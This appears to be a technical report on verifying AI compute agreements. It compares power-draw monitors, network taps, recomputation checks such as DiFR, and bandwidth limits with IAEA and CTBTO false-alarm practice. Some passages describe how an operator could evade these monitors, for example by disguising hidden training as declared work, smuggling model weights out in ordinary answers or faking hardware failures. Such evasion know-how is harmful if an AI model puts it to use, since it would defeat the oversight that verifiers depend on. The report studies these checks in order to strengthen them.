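The monitor that missed everything it was meant to detect had the lowest false-alarm rate of the three, so a verifier who judged monitors by false alarms alone would have chosen it. A low false-alarm rate is no evidence that a monitor works unless someone has also checked its detection rate.

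The loud failure shows a different problem with counting alarms. During 8.35 hours of idling, alarms were on for all but about nine seconds, yet only four started, or about one every two hours. Kimpson therefore reports both how often alarms start and how much of the time they are on, and an agreement that limits false alarms would need to cover both.

### Recordings and control tests

The operator has an interest in the result and controls the chip while the verifier makes the reference. Kimpson's recordings were made honestly, but a verifier can't assume that an operator will be honest. Inspectors would have to witness both the learning and the threshold recordings and be certain that the chip ran only declared work. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, a reference warhead whose signature the others should match. The hard part there is proving that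 the template is genuine.

The recordings should also cover several days. In a rough preliminary check, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of a single answer-generation run. On average, they flagged 29% of windows from the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% from the rest of the same run. These small references used a different rule for flagging windows, so the percentages don't predict the main monitor's false-alarm rate. That monitor learned from more than one day and flagged only five of 850 answer-generation windows, the first window of each of the five runs. The start of a job evidently looks different from the rest of it, so a site that starts jobs often could see more false alarms.

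Witnessed recordings make a silent failure less likely but can't rule it out. To find one, the verifier needs a *control test*, in which it runs known training work and checks that the monitor raises an alarm. In Kimpson's development recordings, the working monitor flagged 100% of windows of undisguised training, while the silent one flagged 0.17%, so a single control test would have exposed the failure.

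A passed control test is less conclusive than a failed one. Kimpson found that a monitor can flag undisguised training almost perfectly while missing a hidden run that looks more like declared work. The controls therefore need to include training that is about as hard to distinguish from declared work as the violations the verifier is worried about. So although the model in the declared-work check can learn without examples of prohibited work, the verifier still needs them to test whether it works.

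Control tests take little computing time because the monitor responds within seconds. By the rule of three, 60 detections in 60 independent tests would show that the miss rate for that kind of training is below 5%, and 300 in 300 that it is below 1%. It would make sense to repeat the tests after every change to the reference, because each change can move the threshold.

Measuring false alarms requires a similar check, on declared work kept out of the reference. Kimpson could not do this for prompt processing, because neither the test day nor the threshold recordings included any. The monitor flagged one of 170 prompt-processing windows, but the model had learned from those windows, so the monitor's false-alarm rate for new prompt processing is unknown.

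### When normal work has no limits

Prompt processing caused far more trouble for classifiers that had not learned from recordings of Kimpson's chip. Kimpson built two such classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings. The one that had also learned from examples of disguised training is the classifier that flagged every window of prompt processing. The other missed the hardest hidden run.

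| Detector | Answer generation flagged | Prompt processing flagged | Hardest hidden run detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp's method, without disguised examples | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's method, with disguised examples | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The same type of classifier, trained on Kimpson's chip | 1.5% | 4% | 100% |
| Declared-work check | 0.6% | 0.6% | 100% |

A classifier that has seen neither prompt processing nor the hardest hidden run has difficulty telling them apart. A verifier could not have known from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings which error to expect. Some of the difficulty may come from differences in equipment, since Kimpson's version of the method reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97%.

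The last two rows are closer because both detectors had learned from the declared work on the monitored chip, including the prompt-processing windows in the table. As a monitor, the classifier also detected all 188 episodes. It raised three false alarms during the 0.475 hours of declared inference, compared with none for the declared-work check, but this difference is too small to show which has the lower false-alarm rate. Whether a detector has learned from the declared work matters more than which of the two methods it uses.

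Detectors that learn normal behavior and flag everything else have a long history of problems in computer security. In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why such detectors had been so hard to use against network intrusions. They argued, in part, that unusual behavior is hard to detect when normal behavior is open-ended, a point Kimpson applies to AI verification. People constantly find new and harmless things to do with a network, so a detector that flags whatever it hasn't seen before will mostly flag harmless activity.

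An AI agreement can avoid part of this problem by requiring operators to declare every job. Any undeclared work then counts as abnormal, even if it is harmless. A treaty could impose this rule on data centers, although administrators of an office network could not impose it on their users.

The rule makes detection easier by requiring more work from the operator. A company that serves many models would have to declare each kind of work and let inspectors record it, then repeat the process when new software changes the power draw. If it updated 10,000 chips without a new recording, all of them might trigger alarms at once. Scher and Thiergart expect most chips to run inference on a fairly small number of models, which would keep the list of declared work manageable. Kimpson's declaration covered three activities on one chip, and the experiment didn't test how recording effort or the false-alarm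 rate grows as the list gets longer.

### An alarm means "undeclared"

An alarm from the declared-work check means only that the chip ran something that wasn't in the declaration, whereas a classifier's alarm means that a window looks like training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI calculations, the monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that performed the steps of training but discarded every update to the model, so no model was trained.

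A higher score doesn't make training more likely either, because hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. An alarm greatly raises the odds that work was undeclared but does little to show whether that work was training.

The base rate of harmless undeclared work therefore limits the share of alarms that can come from training, even with a perfect detector. Suppose that out of 10,000 chip-days, ten involve hidden training and 200 involve harmless work that the operator forgot to declare. A monitor that flagged all undeclared work and no declared work would raise alarms on 210 chip-days, and fewer than 5% of those would involve training.

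The other 200 are false alarms if the agreement prohibits only large training runs. If it also requires operators to declare all their work, each one is a real breach, though usually a trivial one. Operators may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration, so Kimpson recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards.

A classifier could help decide which alarms to investigate first. The one trained on Kimpson's chip raised no alarms in nearly an hour of non-AI work on the test day, so it might have set aside many of the harmless cases. But it was trained on examples of non-AI work, so the lack of an alarm on an unfamiliar kind of work would not be a good reason to close an inquiry.

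## Tests on network traffic and recomputed outputs

A verifier can also record the data that chips send, then repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Repeating the same work doesn't always produce the same output, so the comparison can raise false alarms even when the declaration is true. Researchers have measured error rates for comparing a model's outputs, but the proposals for recording traffic and limiting bandwidth don't include any error rates.

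### What a network tap can record

A *network tap* copies the data that passes along a cable. A tap at the edge of a data center records incoming requests and outgoing answers. A tap between servers records data that the chips exchange, such as the parameter changes they combine at each training step.

Taps between servers give more direct evidence but are harder to use. Baker and colleagues estimate that these links carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so each tap could keep only a random sample. Links between individual chips can carry ten times as much, and tapping them would mean modifying proprietary hardware. The operator might also have to share encryption keys. Baker and colleagues consider confirming that a cluster ran only the declared code an unsolved problem, even when the samples are readable. Nobody can estimate the error rates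 of such a test until there is a method for analyzing the samples.

Taps at the edge of a data center are closer to being practical. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that all traffic into and out of the data center would have to pass through. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one either. It then computes a *hash* of the contents, a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them.

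The operator stores the data, and the verifier receives only the hashes. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility that can recompute the work without showing the data to the verifier. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals inside the device, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

Numerical noise can't cause a false alarm when the facility checks stored data against a hash, because the data either match or don't. An honest operator could still fail the check by losing data, for example when a drive breaks. Cankaya and colleagues haven't tested the device, but they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

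Some answers never arrive because hardware fails. Cankaya and colleagues use failure rates from a large training run at Meta to estimate that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. They suggest screening for suspicious failure rates, because an operator could fake failures to send out a little information. If genuine failures were independent, the daily count would usually stay within about 20 of the average, but a faulty batch of chips could push it much higher without any cheating.

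The edge device also can't observe hidden work inside the building, which is a major limitation. It can only expose the results of that work when they leave.

### Recomputing a sample of the work

Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier check declared inference by rerunning a random sample of requests. To check declared training, the operator would save copies of the model during the run, and the verifier would choose two consecutive copies and repeat the training between them. Both checks would run on computers that the two sides have secured together.

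An operator could evade a limit on training by claiming to serve a large model while serving a version that needs less computing power, then using the spare chips for a hidden training run. Answers recomputed with the claimed model would differ from the recorded ones.

A match between the recomputed and declared outputs shows that the declared work produces the declared result, but the chips may also have done other work. An operator might exaggerate how much computation the declared work needed, for instance by submitting code with useless calculations that the operator never ran. Baker and colleagues therefore propose combining recomputation with power measurements that limit how much work could have gone undeclared. They describe the experimental tests of recomputed training as limited, and most of the measured error rates are for inference.

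### Why honest outputs differ

A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and the server usually picks a token with some randomness. A number called the *seed* determines the random choices, so a verifier who knows the seed should be able to reproduce the answer.

In practice, the logits vary slightly because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is processing. If two tokens have almost the same logit, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

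*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens when only the number of simultaneous requests changes. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness. Across five models and three sets of test questions, the chosen token changed at 0.3–1.3% of steps, mostly where the leading scores were nearly tied.

Small per-token mismatch rates add up over a long answer. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, replayed honest answers from four models. Only 0.4–1.75% of tokens differed, but 41–87% of answers contained at least one difference. A verifier who demanded an exact match would falsely flag 41–87% of these honest answers.

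The parties could instead try to remove the variation. Baker and colleagues list ways to do this, including recording every seed, replaying whole groups of requests together and using integer arithmetic, whose results don't depend on the order of addition. Hardware errors would remain, but the studies Baker and colleagues cite found at most about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. At that rate, 10,000 devices would have a total of two or three errors a year.

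Making outputs exactly reproducible can slow a model down. Chu and colleagues made two models fully reproducible by rechecking 15–19% of steps with slower, deterministic calculations, but a third model needed rechecks at about half its steps. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a leading model deterministic, apparently with little loss of speed.

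The verifier may also need the same type of chip as the operator, which is a problem if the verifier doesn't trust the manufacturer. It could isolate the chips behind network taps, or imitate them in software. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues warned that imitation would be practical only at very small scales, because it takes roughly 10,000 times as much computation.

### How DiFR scores a difference

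If exact reproduction isn't possible, the verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a method that measures how far each token is from the one the verifier would have chosen. The name stands for "divergence from reference," and the main version works as follows:

1. The operator supplies the request, the answer and the seed.
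2. The verifier runs the request and answer through a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the logits at every position, which is several times faster than writing the answer again.
3. The verifier uses the seed to recreate the random number g that the server should have added for each possible token. A token's total score is its logit plus T × g, where T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the answers are.
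4. The verifier finds the token with the highest total score and subtracts the total score of the token that the operator actually sent:

   divergence = highest total score − total score of the operator's token.

5. The verifier averages the divergence over a batch of tokens and flags the batch if the average exceeds a threshold set using honest outputs.

If the tokens match, the divergence is zero. Suppose the verifier's token has a total score of 12.40. An operator's token with a score of 12.38 has a divergence of 0.02, which rounding could easily explain, while one with a score of 9.40 has a divergence of 3. The method caps very large divergences so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate the average.

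Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on several honest setups and several incorrect ones. In one incorrect setup, the server stored each of the model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. In another, it used less precision for the *cache*, the intermediate results a model keeps while writing an answer. The researchers also tried the wrong seed and a slightly higher temperature.

Karvonen and colleagues report performance as the area under the ROC curve, or *AUC*, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. The ordinary AUC gives most of its weight to false-alarm rates that a verifier could never accept, such as 20% or 50%. Because false alarms can cause serious problems in practice, they also report a version that covers only false-alarm rates up to 1%. The table shows both versions for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model to check.

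| Tokens in a batch | 4-bit model, ordinary AUC | 4-bit model, AUC up to 1% false alarms | Less precise cache, AUC up to 1% false alarms | Wrong seed, AUC up to 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.547 | 0.511 | 0.674 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.998 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
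| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The headline result for the 4-bit model, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, is an ordinary AUC. Under the stricter measure, it is 0.977. If Karvonen and colleagues used the standard scaling for this measure, as their numbers suggest, 0.977 corresponds to an average detection rate of about 95% at false-alarm rates up to 1%, and the 0.792 for 100 tokens to just under 60%.

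Detection improves with more tokens because most tokens from an incorrect setup still match the verifier's choice and provide no evidence. Larger batches also average out the variation in honest outputs. The less precise cache changes the output so little that the verifier needs thousands of tokens to detect it.

The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each batch, so a large site could still produce many false alarms. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site where 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If those tokens are grouped into batches of 1,000, checking just one batch in a million would mean about 35,000 checks and 350 false alarms a day.

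### Honest operators with different software

A false-alarm rate measured on one honest setup may not apply to another. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with different but legitimate serving software, its average divergence was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit model. A threshold low enough to catch the 4-bit model in large batches would also flag nearly every large batch from an honest operator who used that software.

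They left those runs out of their main honest sample, reasoning that users have to decide which differences to accept. The parties to an international agreement would need to make the same decision before setting a threshold. They could require operators to use approved software, or include runs from more software in the honest sample and accept a lower detection rate.

Even without those runs, the honest sample for this model was varied enough to hide the small change in temperature. The stricter AUC for that change was no better than chance at 10,000 tokens. When the verifier and operator used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

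Karvonen and colleagues also checked five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model, to the public. Outputs from three of them diverged noticeably from the reference. Two of those three used an older conversation format, which probably explained much of the difference.

If the operator also supplies compressed records of the model's internal calculations, the verifier can reach a decision much sooner. With these records, the stricter AUC for the 4-bit model was 0.985 after two tokens and 1.000 after four. But the operator has to change its serving software to produce them, and the records don't show whether the server chose its tokens properly.

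### Why one suspicious token is weak evidence

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use similar comparisons to look for stolen model parameters hidden in ordinary answers. Their system logs all requests and answers, reruns a random sample on an isolated server and flags tokens that honest variation is unlikely to explain. They set the threshold for flagging using honest traffic.

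For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while the list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token and errors are independent, an honest 500-token answer would have a 5% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 0.01%, and a 99% chance at 1%.

Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine alarms over time. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token classified as dangerous. It raised an alarm in 98–100% of simulated sequences of 250 honest answers.

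They then tried a cumulative test like the one for facility power. It checks whether each answer contains a difference too large to be a near tie, and raises an alarm only if such answers become more common than they were in trusted traffic. They designed it to keep the total chance of a false alarm below 1%, however long monitoring continues. None of the 1,000 honest sequences for each model triggered it.

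This is less evidence than 1,000 independent trials would provide, because the sequences reused a limited set of recorded answers. The 1% limit also holds only while the model, the serving software and the mix of requests stay the same. The cumulative test missed some of the better-disguised attacks, especially on models whose honest outputs varied more.

### How many samples to check

Suppose 0.1% of a site's traffic records come from undeclared work, and recomputation always identifies them. By the formula for repeated looks, a verifier who checks 3,000 random records has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues give a similar example in which 3,200 checks provide 96% confidence. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total amount of traffic, which makes sampling attractive for large sites.

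False alarms add up in the same way. If an honest record has a one in 10,000 chance of failing the check, a verifier who raises an alarm at the first failure would flag about 26% of honest sites in each review.

Requiring several failures reduces that share but also makes real violations easier to miss. The table omits the small contribution that false failures make to detection.

| Records checked | Failures required for an alarm | Detection rate per review | False-alarm rate per review |
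|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 80% | 3.7% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 58% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 97% | 0.4% |

Checking more records while requiring more failures to raise an alarm improves both rates. If one site in 1,000 is cheating, moving from the first row of the table to the last raises the share of alarms that are real from about 0.4% to 21%. As with power readings, this doesn't work if the failures share a cause, such as a software update that changes how a site rounds its calculations.

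The example also assumes that undeclared work accounts for a fairly large share of the traffic, but a secret training run might send out only the finished model. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second at about 200 bytes of traffic per token, would send out roughly 200,000 terabytes a month. If the operator disguised a one-terabyte model as ordinary answers in a month's traffic, and all records were the same size, only about one record in 200,000 would contain part of the model.

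Checking 3,000 records would then catch the operator about 1.4% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such record, the verifier would need to check about 620,000. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 per record, those checks would produce about 62 false failures and typically only three real ones, so the verifier could hardly distinguish the site from an honest one. The verifier could catch such a small leak only if recomputation were almost exactly reproducible.

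### Traffic patterns and bandwidth limits

A verifier could also look at how much data moves between chips, without examining its contents. Baker and colleagues suggest that these traffic patterns could help identify non-AI work, but they consider broad classification too coarse to verify detailed rules on its own. Scher and Thiergart doubted that classifiers would work between rival states. Neither group gives error rates for classification by traffic pattern.

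Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting bandwidth. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry requests and answers, but not the large data exchanges needed to train across many such groups.

A rough calculation shows why this could work. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second and 200 bytes per token, the group needs about 51 megabytes a second to send its answers. If it helped train a 70-billion-parameter model, it might have to send 140 gigabytes at every step. That would take about 46 minutes over the slow connection, while a whole step in an ordinary training run takes about a second. A group working alone, at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, would need about six years to perform 10^25 operations.

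Some legitimate inference also needs a fast connection. For example, an operator that processes prompts on a separate pool of chips has to send the cache to the chips that write the answers. Suppose a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers of two bytes each per layer for every token. The cache for a 10,000-token request is then about 3.3 gigabytes and would take about a minute to transfer. Loading a new 140-gigabyte model would take 46 minutes, the same time as the forbidden training exchange.

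Raising the limit to accommodate this work would defeat its purpose, because a connection fast enough to transfer ten of these caches a second could carry the 140-gigabyte training exchange in just over four seconds. The operator could avoid the problem by keeping both stages of inference within one group, but that might use the chips less efficiently and wouldn't work for a model too large for the group.

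If the hardware enforces the limit, honest operators lose speed but don't trigger alarms. If the verifier only measures traffic and raises an alarm above the limit, cache transfers and model loading can cause false alarms. Scher and Thiergart also count advances in distributed training, which spreads a run across separate groups of chips, among the main difficulties for verification. If such runs need less communication in the future, the parties would have to lower the limit, and more legitimate inference would exceed it.

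## Operating record: false alarms in nuclear safeguards and test-ban monitoring

No verifier has yet monitored an AI agreement, but two nuclear monitoring systems have handled alarms for decades, most of them with innocent causes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The CTBTO, the organization preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, watches for nuclear explosions. Both expect false alarms and have routines for resolving them.

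### Plutonium that is missing only on paper

A plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium powder can't count its material piece by piece, so it has to weigh and analyze it. At the end of each accounting period, inspectors apply the test that Avenhaus and Zamir analyzed to the gap between recorded and measured plutonium. They call this gap *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock.

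Inspectors raise an alarm if MUF is large compared with the standard deviation of its measurement error, σ.

A common convention accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% per accounting period. At an honest plant, MUF exceeds 1.645σ 5% of the time, so if σ is 10 kg, the threshold is

1.645 × 10 ≈ 16.5 kg.

A plant that lost exactly 16.5 kg would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of a loss as to exaggerate it. To be detected 95% of the time, a loss has to reach about 33 kg, which is another 1.645σ above the threshold.

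False-alarm rates other than 5% are also used. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives 1% as an example and mentions limits of two or three standard deviations. The table shows how much lower false-alarm rates reduce sensitivity when σ is 10 kg. The last column uses a loss of 8 kg, the IAEA's benchmark for the amount of plutonium in one bomb.

| False-alarm rate per accounting period | Threshold | Loss detected 95% of the time | Detection rate for an 8 kg loss |
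|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.5 kg | 32.9 kg | 20% |
| 1% | 23.3 kg | 39.7 kg | 6% |
| 0.13% (three standard deviations) | 30 kg | 46.5 kg | 1.4% |

None of these thresholds would reliably detect the loss of 8 kg, one bomb's worth of material. To detect that loss with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate, the plant would have to reduce σ to about 2.4 kg.

The IAEA estimates measurement errors from its own records by comparing operators' and inspectors' measurements of the same items over many inspections. It sets the false-alarm rate before running the test and keeps it low to limit the number of innocent cases it has to investigate.

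A thief who knows the measurement uncertainty, σ, can try to keep the amount stolen within it. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), because measurement error might explain the resulting gap. An operator can also shrink the gap by overstating how much plutonium went into waste, unless inspectors verify those entries. Hidden computation can similarly escape checks on a data center's total energy use if it fits within the uncertainty about the declared work.

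The IAEA therefore tracks the running total as well. Suppose a plant loses 5 kg in every period. With a σ of 10 kg and a 5% false-alarm rate, the IAEA would detect the loss from a single period's accounts 13% of the time. After ten periods, the total loss is 50 kg. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is only 32 kg, and the detection rate rises to 47%. But a measurement error that is always in the same direction accumulates just as steadily, and repeating the measurement doesn't remove it.

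### From a discrepancy to noncompliance

IAEA inspectors have terms for reporting a problem without alleging that anyone cheated. The broadest, *safeguards implementation issue*, covers anything that needs clarification or follow-up. The agency assesses each issue to decide whether it is a possible anomaly.

A *discrepancy* is an inconsistency within the operator's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between either of these and what inspectors observe. Most of the work at this stage is looking for an innocent cause. If nobody finds one, the agency may conclude that declared material is missing. A discrepancy that involves a significant inventory difference counts as a possible anomaly.

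An *anomaly* is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or a problem that prevents the IAEA from reaching a conclusion about a state. Examples include a large MUF, tampering with the agency's equipment, and a refusal to let inspectors in. Because refusing access counts as an anomaly, a state can't avoid one by withholding evidence.

*Noncompliance* is a different kind of finding, and the glossary doesn't define it as the next step after an anomaly. Under the IAEA's Statute, the member states on the Board of Governors decide whether a country is in noncompliance, using evidence from inspectors and statisticians. The Board can report a case to the United Nations Security Council.

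The IAEA has several ways to resolve a discrepancy before a case gets that far. It usually tells the state within 60 days of an inspection which discrepancies it found and whether they have been explained. If the state's answers are inadequate, the agency can seek a special inspection, with access to more places or information than a routine inspection allows. It can also check one kind of evidence against another. For example, a broken seal on a container may indicate theft or accidental damage, so inspectors measure the contents again.

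### Two plutonium shortfalls at Tokai

In 1994, a large plutonium discrepancy at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, became public. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* put it at 70 kg, enough for nine atomic bombs. The Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure.

According to WISE, an antinuclear information service, a spokesman for the operator said that far more plutonium than expected had stuck to the production line. Japanese officials added that IAEA inspectors had verified the amount of residue during a routine visit in April. The physicist Jinzaburo Takagi replied that a discrepancy of this size was itself a reason to doubt Japan's controls.

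The Nuclear Control Institute described the 70 kg of plutonium as unaccounted for, while officials insisted that they knew where it was. Even a correct explanation of an alarm may not restore the verifier's ability to detect a small theft. Plutonium inside machinery is harder to measure than plutonium in a container. If inspectors could measure the residue only to within 10%, they would still be unsure about 7 kg, which is nearly enough for a bomb.

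A second case involved a different plant at Tokai, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In January 2003, government scientists said the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than it should have since 1977. *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (The Japan Times, 2003) reports that by April the science ministry had reduced the shortfall to 59 kg and blamed a computational error. The plant had extracted 6.9 tons of plutonium, so the correction reduced the gap from about 3% of output to under 1%.

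The IAEA confirmed that some past measurements of nuclear material in Japan had been wrong but remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. It expected the corrected amounts to agree with its independent data. Without those data, it would have had to rely on the operator's revised figures.

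The ministry's correction eliminated 147 kg of the shortfall without anyone finding any plutonium. A threshold based on σ does not protect against this kind of false alarm, because the IAEA's estimates of measurement error exclude mistakes such as miscopied numbers. The real false-alarm rate can therefore be higher than the 1% or 5% the test is designed to produce. The same would be true of an AI agreement if operators made clerical errors in their declarations.

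### How analysts review seismic alarms

The CTBTO's network of monitoring stations records vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Almost none of what it detects comes from nuclear explosions. Its final bulletins for 2001 to 2024 list about 800,000 events, most of them earthquakes. The only known nuclear explosions in those years were North Korea's six announced tests between 2006 and 2017, so the base rate is less than one in 100,000 events.

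Computers combine signals from different stations into a list of possible events, and produce versions of it one, four and six hours after the signals arrive. Analysts then review the last version. They correct the events' times and locations, reject events that the software assembled from unrelated signals, and search for events that it missed.

*25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* (Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts 1.27 million events on the last automatic list between June 1999 and May 2023. Analysts saved 945,000 events, of which 760,000 met the stricter requirements for the final bulletin. The saved total is 26% smaller than the automatic total, but analysts rejected more than 26% of the automatic events because some of the events they saved weren't on the automatic list.

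*Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre* (Ali and Alamneh, 2025) estimates that analysts added about 17% of the events in the final bulletin, mostly small ones. If the same share applies to all saved events, about 784,000 of them came from the automatic list, and analysts rejected roughly 38% of that list. By the same reasoning, about half of the automatic events never reached the final bulletin. Both rates are approximate, partly because analysts sometimes split one automatic event into several.

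Analysts review an automatic list that averages about 145 events a day. Qorbani and colleagues report that at least 20% of the workload exceeds the analysts' capacity. The unit often needs two outside helpers.

Better software has reduced both kinds of error. From July 2018 to July 2019, the CTBTO compared its established program with NET-VISA, a newer machine-learning program that uses the same detections. The older program missed 30% of the events in the final bulletin, and 56% of the events it reported had no match there. NET-VISA missed 14%, and 53% of its events had no match. These miss rates aren't directly comparable with the 17% above, because the comparison used a different rule for deciding when two events were the same.

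When NET-VISA's developers decided how much past data it should learn from, they gave a false event a tenth of the weight of a missed one. That makes sense at this stage, where a false event only takes up an analyst's time but a missed one may never be reviewed. A false alarm would be far more serious if it led directly to an inspection, so a verifier needs different relative weights for false alarms and misses, and probably a different threshold, at each stage.

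Another program could help analysts decide what to check first. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, a 2026 preprint, describes a classifier that uses information about which stations should have detected an event but didn't. It identified over 72% of the false events on the first automatic list and wrongly flagged 5% of the valid ones. If 400 of 1,000 events were false, deleting every flagged event would raise the valid share from 60% to 84% but also remove 30 valid events. Losing 5% of valid events without a human check is too risky when the system is looking for one explosion among more than 100,000 events.

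### Separating earthquakes from explosions

Most events that survive the analysts' review are real but natural. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham (2025), in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, describe how the CTBTO then screens them automatically with three tests:

- **Depth.** Many earthquakes begin far deeper than anyone can drill.
- **Wave strength.** Earthquakes produce stronger waves along the Earth's surface, relative to the waves that pass through its interior, than explosions do.
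- **Underwater sound.** An explosion in the ocean has a distinctive sound, so a station that doesn't hear it can help rule out an explosion at sea.

An event is "screened out" if any one test points clearly enough to a natural cause. The table applies the typical shares to a year with 35,000 events.

| Result of screening | Share of events | Events in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 32% | 11,200 |
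| Below magnitude 3.5, so not considered | 35% | 12,250 |
| Not enough data for any test | 19% | 6,650 |
| Tested but not screened out | 14% | 4,900 |

The tests failed to show that the events in the last row were natural, but that doesn't necessarily make them suspicious. About 90,000 events have fallen into this category since 2001. Even if they include all six North Korean nuclear tests, only about one in 15,000 was a nuclear explosion. If each event led to an accusation, there would now be about 13 false accusations a day.

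The CTBTO sends its data to governments and leaves them to draw conclusions and make any accusations. Governments can still be wrong, as the United States was in 1997 when it suspected that an earthquake under the Kara Sea was a Russian nuclear test.

The CTBTO has chosen not to use a fourth test, which compares two types of waves recorded at nearby stations. Using it would leave fewer innocent events for governments to consider, but a technical working group of the CTBTO's member states concluded that it might also screen out a real explosion. The computers still calculate the test's score, but it has no effect on the result.

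Screening works best for large events. It removes about 95% of those above magnitude 6, but only 45% of those between 3.5 and 4. Too few stations clearly record many of these smaller events. An AI verifier would probably face the same problem with small training runs, whose signals are weaker and resemble more kinds of permitted work.

Mine blasts are harder to rule out than earthquakes because they are explosions near the surface. Many are below magnitude 3.5, so the CTBTO doesn't screen them. The treaty asks countries to volunteer information about any single chemical explosion equivalent to at least 300 tons of TNT. Seismic waves alone can't show whether a large blast was chemical or nuclear, so the network also looks for radioactive material.

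### Radioactive xenon from medical-isotope plants

Nuclear explosions produce large amounts of radioactive xenon, a gas that can escape from an underground test because it doesn't react with the surrounding rock. The network looks for four isotopes of xenon (Bowyer, *A Review of Global Radioxenon Background Research and Issues*, 2020). Their half-lives range from nine hours to about 12 days, so the gas can travel thousands of kilometers before it decays but doesn't accumulate in the atmosphere.

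Plants that make medical isotopes release the same gas. They briefly place uranium in a reactor, then dissolve it to extract molybdenum-99, which decays into an isotope used in hospital scans. Dissolving the uranium frees the xenon. In 2013, about ten countries had such plants, and doctors used medical isotopes in more than 30 million diagnostic procedures a year (CTBTO, 2013), so no one could reasonably ask the plants to stop.

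Bowyer gives the emissions in becquerels, or radioactive decays per second. A nuclear power plant releases about a billion becquerels of xenon a day, while an isotope plant releases between one billion and 10 trillion. Past underground tests released from less than a billion to 1,000 trillion in total. A large isotope plant can therefore release more xenon in a day than some nuclear tests did in total.

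Analysts compare the proportions of the four xenon isotopes to tell the sources apart. This works fairly well for power reactors, which irradiate their fuel for much longer, but the mixture from an isotope plant can closely resemble that from an explosion. Air from several sources may also mix on the way to a station, which can make civilian xenon look like the trace of a test or hide a real one. In many samples, at least one isotope is too faint to measure, so analysts use weather models to work out where the air came from and whether a known plant could explain the reading.

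The test-ban monitoring network detects xenon from civilian sources every day, according to *Emissions from Nuclear Power Plants and Medical Isotope Production Facilities* (2023). The CTBTO reported up to 400 detections a year at one station and only one a year at others. A single threshold would therefore produce very different false-alarm rates across stations.

The negotiators who designed the network in the 1990s knew little about this background. Scientists learned about it by installing detectors, first in the northeastern United States and Europe and later in places such as Kuwait and Indonesia. Bowyer notes that the measurements often disagreed with theoretical calculations. For example, reactors sometimes released only one of the four isotopes when they started up, and in regions with many reactors, start-ups were more common than scientists had expected. The simulated false-alarm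 rates for data-center power still need to be checked against real measurements.

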